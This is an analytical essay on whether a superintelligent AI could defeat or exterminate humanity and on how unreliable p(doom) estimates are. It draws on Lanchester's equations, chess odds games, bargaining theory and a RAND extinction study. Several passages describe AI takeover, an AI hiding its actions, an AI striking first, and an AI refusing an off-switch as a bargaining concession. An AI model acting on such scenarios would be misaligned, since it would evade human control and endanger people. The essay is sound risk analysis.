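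During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for battles that treat quality and quantity separately. Let H be the number of human fighters and R the number of rival units, and let h and r be the rates at which one human and one rival unit disable opponents. If everyone can aim at anyone, the human side loses r × R fighters per unit of time, and the rival loses h × H. The quantity hH² − rR² then stays constant throughout the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and *squared* numbers wins. Under this "square law", humans who outnumber the rival's units by 10 to 1 are evenly matched with them if each unit is 100 times as effective as a human.

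If the fighters instead meet one at a time, or fire blindly into an area, a larger force can't concentrate its fire. Under this "linear law", the quantities to compare are hH and rR, without the squares, and humans need to outnumber the rival by 100 to 1. If 20,000 people fight 1,000 such units, the people win with about 17,300 left under the square law, but the rival wins with 800 units left under the linear law.

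Lanchester derived both laws from theory. In 1954 J. H. Engel fitted the square law to the battle of Iwo Jima and closely matched American losses, although he had daily figures only for the American side. Later analysts tried both laws on larger Second World War battles, such as Kursk and the Ardennes, and neither fitted well. The laws also predict a winner rather than a probability. They assume that both sides fight to the end with constant effectiveness and no reinforcements.

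A software rival could break the last assumption by copying itself, so humans might not outnumber it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* sets aside why AI systems might want to overthrow humanity and considers what would happen if they tried. It assumes the systems have only human-like abilities in research and planning, plus the ability to coordinate, and still expects people to be in trouble.

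### Chess with missing pieces

People can use chess to test how far resources make up for skill. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program far stronger than any human, and its developers run versions that start the game without some of their pieces, which chess players call "giving odds". The human starts with more material and less skill, which is roughly humanity's position at the start of a confrontation.

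How much missing material a chess engine can overcome depends partly on whether it has been trained to play without it. In March 2024 the grandmaster David Navara beat a Leela that was missing a knight, with six wins, two losses and two draws. That December Awonder Liang, rated almost the same as Navara, won one game, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that the developers had meanwhile replaced the general-purpose network with one trained for playing at odds. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers, reports that Hikaru Nakamura later lost a fast match 14–2 against Leela without a knight. Nakamura expected a missing rook to make much more difference, but he lost the match at those odds too, by 9.5 to 4.5.

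In most of those games, the human had only a few minutes for all their moves. More time helps people a great deal. In January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, played eight games against Leela, which started each game without a knight. With an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, he won two, lost one and drew five.

A larger test took place in Jerusalem in November 2025, with 90 minutes a game and prize money to keep the players serious. Leela started without a rook in 31 games, winning 18, drawing eight and losing five. Its score of 22 out of 31, or 71%, corresponds to an advantage of 155 Elo points. The players' average rating was 2,166, so Leela performed at 2,321, about the level of a strong club master. Every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another chess program, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

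In fast games against some of the world's top 50 players, the same program, playing without a rook, had a performance rating of 2,909. Leela played quickly in both settings, so the difference of nearly 600 points comes mainly from how long the humans had to think. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent is expected to score 97%.

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes the results, up to March 2026, of the most recent challenge, in which Leela gave up its queen, the most powerful piece, for one of the opponent's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a high online rating to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. At three minutes a game, Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games against strong players. Kaufman then added a second per move. In more than 400 further games, only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's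 best fast players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get noticeably worse with every minute or second added.

A novice can still beat Leela if its handicap is big enough. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a LessWrong post about thousands of such games, had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess but beat a Leela that was missing both bishops and both knights after about nine attempts. Superhuman search helps less when there are fewer moves to search, and the reader said Leela had so few pieces left that they could check each of its possible moves for danger.

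The post recommends these games to people who assume that structural advantages always beat intelligence in a conflict. The results refute that assumption, even if the data are somewhat biased in Leela's favour, as the post says they may be. They don't show how much industrial capacity humanity would need to offset a rival's greater intelligence. Leela had practised against programs that imitate human players, whereas a superintelligence would have no earlier wars with humanity to learn from. On the other hand, chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, while a real conflict would give the rival many more options, including some that people haven't thought of.

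### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think no formula is necessary. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish 17, another chess program. An ordinary player can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. The page argues that as an AI acting in the real world gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, while it becomes easier to predict that it will reach its goal.

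AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the book's conclusion, that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, as the "one easy call" about a future that is otherwise hard to imagine. A critic can't refute this conclusion simply by asking how the AI would win, because a person who couldn't say how the chess engine Stockfish would win a game would still be right to bet on it.

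It also isn't obvious that having billions of people would help humanity. A post on the EA Forum, *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, imagines all the world's grandmasters working together against the chess program AlphaZero, making one move a day. Nobody has tried this, but the writer would bet their life savings on AlphaZero. In this kind of contest, many weaker minds don't add up to a stronger one, whereas in Lanchester's equations greater numbers always help.

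Stockfish's victory is an easy call because the two sides start level and Stockfish has a long record of beating people. Before the odds games in Jerusalem, nobody could have confidently predicted whether Leela, playing without a rook, would beat a player rated 2,400, although Leela was much the better player. Kaufman puts that match at about even. Whether a superintelligence would win therefore depends on how large humanity's head start is compared with the gap in ability, and Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that the gap is far larger than the head start.

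They could reply that a superintelligence would win by definition, if the word means a system better than all of humanity at getting its way in the real world, whatever the two sides start with. But that definition only moves the uncertainty to an earlier step in the argument, because it is then less certain that anyone can build such a system.

### Matter, time and information

Critics dispute that a superintelligence's victory is an easy call, pointing to things it couldn't get just by thinking. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls chess a poor model for such a conflict and argues that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict or control fully.

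But to win without full control, a rival would only need to do better than people, who face the same complexity. Unpredictability makes superior ability less decisive, which means a lower m in the contest success function. At a 100-to-1 disadvantage, lowering m from 1 to 0.5 raises the weaker side's chance of winning from 1% to 9.1%.

Sotos (2021) argues in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* that an intelligence can affect people only through the systems it is connected to, such as machines, weapons or words. Stalin could have a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security services. Someone with the same brain in Switzerland could not have done it. Even a perfect plan may require equipment that takes months or years to make, which could give people time to interfere. Sotos therefore recommends securing the dangerous systems that already exist, which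 would also protect against human attackers.

He also tries to calculate how little a superintelligence would add to the danger. Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a probability P of doing so in any year. Civilisation then has a 50% chance of ending within ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years. With 3,000 people and a P of one in a million, that is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P shortens this by only 28 days.

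The result depends almost entirely on giving the superintelligence the same P as a person. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a P of 5% a year, which he says would be equivalent to about 50,000 more people. Adding it to his formula reduces the 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 such people is more likely and will come sooner, but that affects which danger to prioritize and doesn't make the superintelligence harmless. His argument about time is stronger. It matches the chess results, where extra minutes were worth hundreds of rating points to the humans, but it assumes that people notice the danger while the rival is still preparing.

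The third limit is information. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Suppose a system starts at an intelligence of 1 and its effort each year is half its current intelligence. After ten years, it reaches 148 if resistance stays at 1, because growth is exponential, but only 6 if resistance rises in step with intelligence, because growth is then linear.

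Benthall argues that resistance does rise, at least for prediction, which most other skills depend on. A system can make its calculations more accurate only until they are perfect, and faster only until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its starting assumptions without evidence from the outside world. So a system that only rewrites its own code will soon stop getting better at prediction.

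But AI companies already supply their systems with huge amounts of hardware and data, and a system with money could buy more. Benthall admits that his argument isn't decisive, and he provisionally accepts that a system with a large enough lead in intelligence would decide the fate of the world. He disputes that such a lead would open up quickly, so his argument concerns the size of the capability gap and has little bearing on humanity's chances once the gap exists.

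### Could AI kill everyone?

Winning a conflict is easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues examined the harder task in a 2025 study. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove this by examining three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to humanity's existence.

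Vermeer gives the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Extinction would be immensely hard to bring about, and none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team couldn't rule it out. An AI would need all of the following, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to get people's help and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
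- the ability to keep going without people once society collapses.

The team gave no probabilities, and Vermeer doubts that such figures are much use to policymakers. He thinks it plausible that somebody will build an AI with all four, perhaps without intending to. He still opposes stopping AI development, because people value its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

These requirements would stop most AI systems, but they are a weaker barrier to a superintelligence. By definition it would be far better than people at persuasion and planning, which would meet the third requirement and help with the second. The main obstacles would then be the first and fourth. An AI whose goal was resources or security might not aim for extinction but could cause it as a side effect, a possibility that Vermeer's list doesn't cover.

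The study also set a very strict standard for extinction. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. An AI could therefore fall short of RAND's standard and still kill nearly ten times as many people as the forecasting studies require for a catastrophe.

### Why the two sides might settle

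All of this assumes that the two sides fight. In *Paradigm Shift* (2025), Lake and Wan describe how scholars have come to see war as a failure of bargaining. Both sides lose by fighting, so some settlement would nearly always leave both better off, and the puzzle is why they don't reach it. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), applies this theory to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's.

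Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 1. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p and humanity wins everything with probability 1 − p, but the war destroys a share c of the resources. On average, war is worth p(1 − c) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − c) to humanity. These add up to 1 − c, so a peaceful division has an extra c to share, and both sides can get more than they expect from fighting.

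| AI's chance of winning (p) | Share that war destroys (c) | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to humanity | Human share in a settlement that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% to 60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8% to 28% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0.01% to 0.02% |

In the second row the AI is much stronger, but it still prefers 80% in peace to a war worth 72% to it. Unequal power shrinks the human share but doesn't remove the reason to settle. Peace depends on c, the cost of war, because the range of possible deals is exactly c wide.

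The last row shows what happens when one side can win with almost no losses. A deal is still possible in theory, but it saves the AI at most 0.01% of the resources, and enforcing a treaty or living alongside people could easily use up more than that. Goldstein accepts this limit and restricts his argument to AI with roughly human-level power. He says that such models don't apply to people who step on anthills. By the same reasoning, they don't apply to a superintelligence with an overwhelming lead. But an AI that grows more powerful over time may pass through the range where bargaining makes sense, and a settlement reached then could matter later if it lasted.

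### When bargaining fails

Goldstein expects bargaining between AI and people to fail more easily than bargaining between states, partly because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose war would destroy 20% of the resources. If the AI believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it won't accept less than 64% of the resources (0.8 × 0.8). If people believe they have a 60% chance, they won't accept less than 48% (0.6 × 0.8). Together the two sides demand 112% of the resources, so no division can satisfy both.

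Nobody has a good way to measure an AI's strength in war, which makes such disagreement likely and so could help cause a confrontation. Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and there has been no earlier war between the two sides to learn from. Each side might bluff. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident, because many don't believe an AI could ever be more than an obedient tool.

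A second problem arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the two sides divide the resources twice, now and in ten years, and the winner of a war fought now keeps them both times. War destroys 10% of the resources. The AI has a 30% chance of winning today and will have a 95% chance in ten years. If people attack now, they can expect 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, each time, for a total of 1.26. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 now and 0.145 later, because the AI could by then expect 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, from a war. That totals 1.145, so attacking is better for people even if the AI offers to give up everything it has today.

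The AI could promise to be generous in ten years, but by then nothing would force it to keep its word. It might also foresee the attack and strike first. Goldstein's historical example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to prevent such a shift in power. Sudden jumps in ability are the most dangerous, because gradual change leaves time to renegotiate. Some possible compromises would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch, for example, would be weaker in every later negotiation.

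The third problem is keeping a war limited once it has started. In Goldstein's example, each side's payoff is 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

Human enemies build that trust through obvious limits that apply to both sides, such as a coastline, the difference between soldiers and civilians, or the rule against using nuclear weapons. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. People would then have no comparable targets to spare in return for the safety of their own civilians, so a war could become total even if neither side wanted that.

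Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, trading with AI systems so that peace is worth more to them, and perhaps giving them territory. Several of these proposals would make AI systems more secure or more powerful, which is a poor idea if they will eventually become too powerful to need the bargain.

### Losing without dying out

A confrontation can end in many ways, and the chance of winning covers only one of them.

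| How it ends | Have humans lost the war? | Have they lost control for good? | Are they extinct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans win, but two billion people die | No | No | No |
| Humans lose a limited war and keep part of the world's resources under a lasting settlement | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| The rival takes control and leaves most people alive | Yes | Yes | No |
| The rival takes control and a few hundred thousand people survive | Yes | Yes | Only if the species fails to recover |
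| The rival kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row is a catastrophe by the forecasters' definition even though humans win, but the third, in which humans are defeated as completely as the Aztecs were, is not necessarily one.

Humanity's survival odds depend on both its chance of winning and the chance that a defeat leads to extinction. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of winning across an 800-point gap, as the Elo curve implies, and half of all defeats end in extinction. If humanity always survives when it wins, its survival odds are 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5, or 50.5%. With a gap of 2,400 points, the chance of winning falls to one in a million, but the survival odds fall only to just over 50%. If one defeat in ten led to extinction, the survival odds would be about 90% for both gaps.

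When the capability gap is large, then, the estimated chance of survival depends much less on which of the three formulas is used than on what the rival is assumed to do after it wins. Bargaining theory offers little help at that point, because people would have almost nothing left to bargain with. RAND's fourth requirement might protect them for a time, since a rival that still needs human workers to run its power stations has a reason to keep some of them alive.

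## Why survival figures from models are fragile, and what they can be used for

If a model of a confrontation puts humanity's chance of winning at one in a million, the true chance could easily be thousands of times higher or lower. When a model extrapolates far beyond its data, the result depends mostly on which formula the modeller picks, and that formula may be wrong. Errors in the inputs compound when the inputs are multiplied together. People also change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. Researchers disagree about whether governments should use such figures at all.

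### Formulas that agree until it matters

The usual Elo curve gives the weaker player a one-in-a-million chance at a gap of 2,400 points, but other formulas also fit ordinary chess results. Elo's original version assumed that each player's performance varies from game to game along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points. A third version might keep the usual curve but assume that luck alone, such as a sudden illness, decides one game in 100 and favours each side equally often.

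| Rating gap | Usual Elo curve | Bell curve | Usual curve, with 1% of games left to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24.0% | 24.0% | 24.3% |
| 400 | 9.1% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.23% | 1.5% |
| 2,400 | 1 in a million | 1 in 93 quadrillion | 1 in 200 |

At 200 points, where there are plenty of games to check against, the three versions give nearly the same answer. At 2,400 points, the highest answer is more than 400 trillion times the lowest. Measuring the gap more precisely hardly helps. Changing it to 2,300 points raises the usual curve's answer from one in a million to 1.8 in a million, whereas switching to the bell curve at 2,400 points divides the answer by 93 billion. The version with luck is the most realistic for a war, but its answer for any large gap is half of the assumed 1%.

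Extrapolation works better when a well-tested theory links the small cases to the large ones, and there is no such theory for a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, give asteroids as an example where the theory does exist. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and physics relates an asteroid's size to the energy it releases. Data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture.

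The data on AI are also a poor guide to the risk from future systems. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, compares AI with terrorism, where analysts can fit a trend to the death tolls of many attacks. AI has killed too few people for a good trend line. Any line would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

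A computer can make a weak extrapolation look stronger. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) says that models like World3, the simulation used in the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* to warn of environmental collapse, give predictions of doom an "illusory objectivity". He sees the same problem in forecasts about AI. His complaint applies equally to reassuring models, such as Caballero's calculation about hostile aliens, which had several decimal places but a hundredfold error in its last line.

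### When the model itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Anyone who wants the probability itself has to add the case in which the argument fails. For survival in a confrontation, the formula is:

P(survival) = P(survival, if the model is right) × P(model is right) + P(survival, if the model is wrong) × P(model is wrong)

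Suppose a model gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of survival, but there is a 5% chance that the model is wrong, in which case humanity has a 50% chance of surviving. The overall chance of survival is then 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or about 2.5%. This is 25,000 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the model is wrong.

If more data lowered the model's estimate to one in a billion, the total would still be 2.5%, because it depends on the 5% and the 50%, which don't come from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that any allowance for model error is ultimately a guess, since no model can estimate the chance that it is itself wrong. They are right, but leaving out the correction amounts to guessing that the chance of model error is zero, which is a much worse guess.

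The same correction raises very low estimates of extinction and lowers very high ones. Ord and colleagues imagine a safety report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Someone whose argument puts the chance of extinction at 99.9% might give that argument a 20% chance of being wrong, and put the risk at 10% if it is. Their overall estimate should then be 0.8 × 99.9% + 0.2 × 10%, or about 82%.

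The correction therefore moves both pessimistic figures near 0% and optimistic figures near 100% towards the middle, but barely changes moderate ones. If a model gives humanity a 40% chance of survival, the same 5% and 50% raise it only to 40.5%.

It also applies to the output of a formula or a single argument, and not automatically to a person's final judgement. The superforecasters' one in a million for extinction by 2030 may already include some allowance for being wrong, but that allowance can't have been large. A 1% chance that they had misjudged AI badly, with a 1% risk of extinction in that case, would alone have produced 0.01%, a hundred times their answer.

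#### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how common serious mistakes are in published research. One study estimated that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Retractions cover only errors that people notice and consider serious. Another study found flaws, mostly from rounding and copying, in roughly 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

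An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat to estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred, partly because the theory of his day didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another used metric ones.

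A formula for the outcome of a confrontation can fail in all three ways, and most easily in the first, because no tested theory connects ability with victory between such unequal sides. The example's 5% chance that the model is wrong is therefore low. Someone who thinks the model is as likely to be wrong as right, and keeps the example's 50% chance of survival if it is wrong, gets a survival chance of 25%.

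Even careful physicists have made mistakes about the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis put the yearly risk that an American collider would convert the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion. The argument took about 30 steps, and if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years before two researchers noticed that the analysis hadn't allowed for the fact that only people on surviving planets can look back at a safe record. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but it depended on further reasoning that could also be wrong.

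A physicist speaking at Oxford gave a more extreme figure, putting the chance of a black-hole disaster at Europe's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance of such a low figure being wrong is far greater than the chance of disaster it describes.

Several independent arguments can make a conclusion much more reliable. The physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider argued that any tiny black hole would decay almost at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made dangerous charged ones on Earth. If that was wrong too, the fastest-growing kinds would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers still see. If three independent arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 8,000.

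The formulas for a confrontation (the Elo curve, the contest function and Lanchester's equations) all assume that the two sides fight and that a few fixed numbers describe their abilities. If a rival's abilities change during the conflict, all three fail, so their agreement adds little evidence that any of them is right.

#### Does the argument prove too much?

Some people object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way that dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. A machine that seeks power is different, because people can describe how building it might lead to disaster.

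Another objection is that their own argument might be wrong. They accept this and apply the formula to that argument too. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the safety report's figure of one in a billion should be taken at face value, and a 10% chance that the corrected figure of one in a million is right. The combined estimate is about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

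### Multiplying uncertain numbers

Modellers usually enter a single best guess for each step of a model. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show how this can mislead in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. The paradox is that our galaxy has so many stars that alien civilisations should be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of one.

In Sandberg and colleagues' simplified example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance of it having none is around 4 in 10⁴⁴. But when they repeatedly drew the nine factors at random from their ranges, the galaxy was empty 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make life extremely rare everywhere.

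Their method can be applied to a chain of six steps towards a disaster. Suppose the six are unrelated, and the forecaster knows only that each has a probability between 0.1 and 1, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that a value between 0.1 and 0.2 is as likely as one between 0.5 and 1.

| Way of summarising the product | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply the midpoints of the ranges (0.55⁶) | 2.8% |
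| Mean | 0.36% |
| Median | 0.1% |
| Middle 90% of results | 0.007% to 1.5% |

Each factor has a median of about 0.316 and a mean of 0.9 ÷ ln 10, or about 0.391. Raising these to the sixth power gives a median of 0.1% and a mean of 0.36% for the product. The top of the 90% range is more than 200 times the bottom, although each factor varies only tenfold. A forecaster who takes the midpoint of every factor's range gets 2.8%, which is above the 90% range.

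People disagree about whether to quote the mean or the median. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to AI and calculated a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by an out-of-control AI. Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the inputs are so uncertain, and prefers to say that the risk is probably below 3%. In the EA Forum discussion of this work, a reader replied that Bates had greatly overstated how confident anyone should be in using a geometric mean to combine people's estimates. Bates accepted that there was a reasonable case for the ordinary mean.

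For an event that can happen only once, the mean is the probability. A reader who can't tell which of several forecasters is right should average their answers for the same reason. In the galaxy example, one in a billion is the correct chance for any single star, but it is a mistake to treat the 100 billion stars as independent, because the same unknown factors apply to all of them. Humanity's first confrontation with a superintelligence would happen only once, so it is comparable to a single star. The full range still matters, because a government can use it to work out how much it could gain from research before acting.

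As with the routes to survival, a shared cause makes the product larger on average. If the six factors were always equal to each other, the product's median would still be 0.1%, but its mean would be 7.2%, twenty times as high as with unrelated factors.

These calculations also bear on whether an extraterrestrial rival exists at all. Caballero multiplied by a single figure, 15,785 civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues combined randomly chosen published estimates of each factor and got a median of 100 civilisations in the galaxy, a mean of 53 million, and a 30% chance that we are alone. If we may well have been alone all along, we don't need to explain the silent sky by supposing, as some people do, that civilisations usually destroy themselves. The silence then gives us no special reason to be pessimistic about our own survival.

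### Forecasts that change what happens

Astronomers can ignore human behaviour when they estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth, but not when they forecast whether one will wipe out humanity, because people might deflect it. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor explains that if astronomers were sure people would deflect an asteroid, they could put the risk near zero, but it would be a serious mistake to conclude that nobody needs to try.

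Low forecasts for AI may contain the same assumption. A commenter on Hanania's article suspects that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Citing their forecasts as a reason not to regulate would then be circular.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% if governments do little and 1% if they respond strongly. A forecaster who thinks a strong response is 90% likely would put the overall risk at 2.9%. If politicians find that figure reassuring and the chance of a strong response drops to 30%, the risk rises to 14.3%.

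If everyone believes a forecast and responds to it, there may be only one value at which it is accurate. Suppose again that the risk is 20% without a strong response and 1% with one, and that each percentage point in the published forecast makes a strong response five points more likely, until it is certain. A forecast of 20% would guarantee a response, so the true risk would be 1%. A forecast of 1% would make a response only 5% likely, so the true risk would be about 19%. The forecast would match the true risk only at about 10.3%, where a response is about as likely as not. Real governments don't react so predictably, but the example shows why it may have been right to give a warning that turns out to be too high.

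Warnings can also do damage. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), thinks forecasts of AI doom do more harm than good. She says predictions are guesses coloured by what people want, and warns about technology companies that sell risk management while making the whole system riskier. A high forecast might also push a country to build superintelligence before its rivals. Whether publishing a forecast reduces the danger depends on who reads it and what they can do about it, and a model of the confrontation can't show either.

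A reader's comment under the 2024 essay goes further and claims that probabilities are useless here, because nobody can define what would happen to AI without any effort to make it safe. Companies want their products to do as they are told, so some safety work is part of ordinary business. The missing baseline is a problem for a p(doom) stated without conditions. But a government choosing between two specified policies doesn't need that baseline, because it can compare the estimated risk under each policy.

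### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that estimates of extinction by AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. A forecaster can convince a sceptic by citing past frequencies, deducing the answer from a trusted theory or having a good track record. They think all three fail here, because nothing similar has happened, there is no theory, and skill at forecasting elections needn't carry over to forecasting extinction.

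They add that a forecaster's track record can't show whether they exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better Brier score.

That number overstates the difficulty because it was calculated for two forecasters answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them equally, and about 80,000 questions are enough. A simpler test needs far fewer. By the rule of three, if someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, 1% is probably too high. But forecasters don't have 300 events that resemble extinction by AI and can be checked within a few years, so the objection about dissimilar events is the stronger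 one.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic rule, which the forecasting site Metaculus uses, a person who gives 0% to something that happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has reason to answer near the top of their range. This doesn't necessarily distort the forecast. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should answer with the mean, 0.505%, which is about half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one.

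Their political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They say a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that limits the release of AI models must be able to justify the limits to the people who lose by them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't do that. They think governments should prefer policies that are useful even if the risk turns out to be negligible.

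Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in September 2026, when p(doom) was in the news, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new preface, they say that the latest estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024 and mainly make vague fears look like measurements. They want policymakers to understand that these numbers, unlike most others they see, don't come from a tested method. They add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead and don't oppose forecasting in general (Narayanan advises the LEAP panel).

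#### Doing nothing is also a choice

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the problem with the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when engineers warned that the cold could make it fail but had no large trials to cite. The essay argues that rough, disputed probabilities are normal in risk management and unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. He doesn't know how worried he ought to be, but he thinks the stakes are high enough that many people should be looking into the risk. He has agreed to advise a new institute on AI safety.

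A government that rejects a safety measure also makes an implicit estimate of the risk. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of everyone's death by a tenth, and the government considers the policy's downsides as bad as losing a million lives. With eight billion people alive, the policy is worth adopting if the risk is above 1 million ÷ (0.1 × 8 billion), or 0.125%. If the government refuses, it acts as if the risk were lower than that or the policy less effective.

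One of Hanania's readers says that policy should be very similar whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%. The same arithmetic shows when this is true.

| Cost of the policy, in equivalent lives | Risk at which it becomes worthwhile | Adopt at 0.38%? | Adopt at 2%? | Adopt at 17%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.125% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10 million | 1.25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 million | 12.5% | No | No | Yes |

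Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is enough to justify a cheap measure, such as testing new systems before release, so the exact number doesn't matter there. But 2% and 17% may lead to opposite decisions about a worldwide halt to AI development, which could delay medicines and leave many people poorer. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in this second case, because the decision depends on a number nobody can defend to within a factor of ten.

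A risk researcher, commenting on a blog by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, therefore recommends starting with the decision, calculating the level of risk at which it would change, and only then asking whether the risk is above or below that threshold. That question is often easier to answer than how large the risk is.

Others set a threshold without any calculation. *The basic argument for AI safety* holds that research and precautions are justified if there is a 1% chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that humanity can't be confident of surviving. This isn't a 1% chance of extinction, since a dangerous technology may still do no harm, and the argument would only weakly support a ban. A commenter answered that there is almost no evidence that such technology is near. A threshold argument has to answer this kind of objection, because without a minimum standard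 of evidence, any sufficiently terrible story would justify action. *Big Bang, Low Bar* says this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor dispute those probabilities, so the reply only works for someone who already gives them some weight.

#### Does uncertainty favour caution or freedom?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They might reply that they only need to compare two policies, but forecasters can defend their figures in the same way. Comparing the LEAP panel's figures for slow and rapid AI progress can inform a decision even if both are several times too high.

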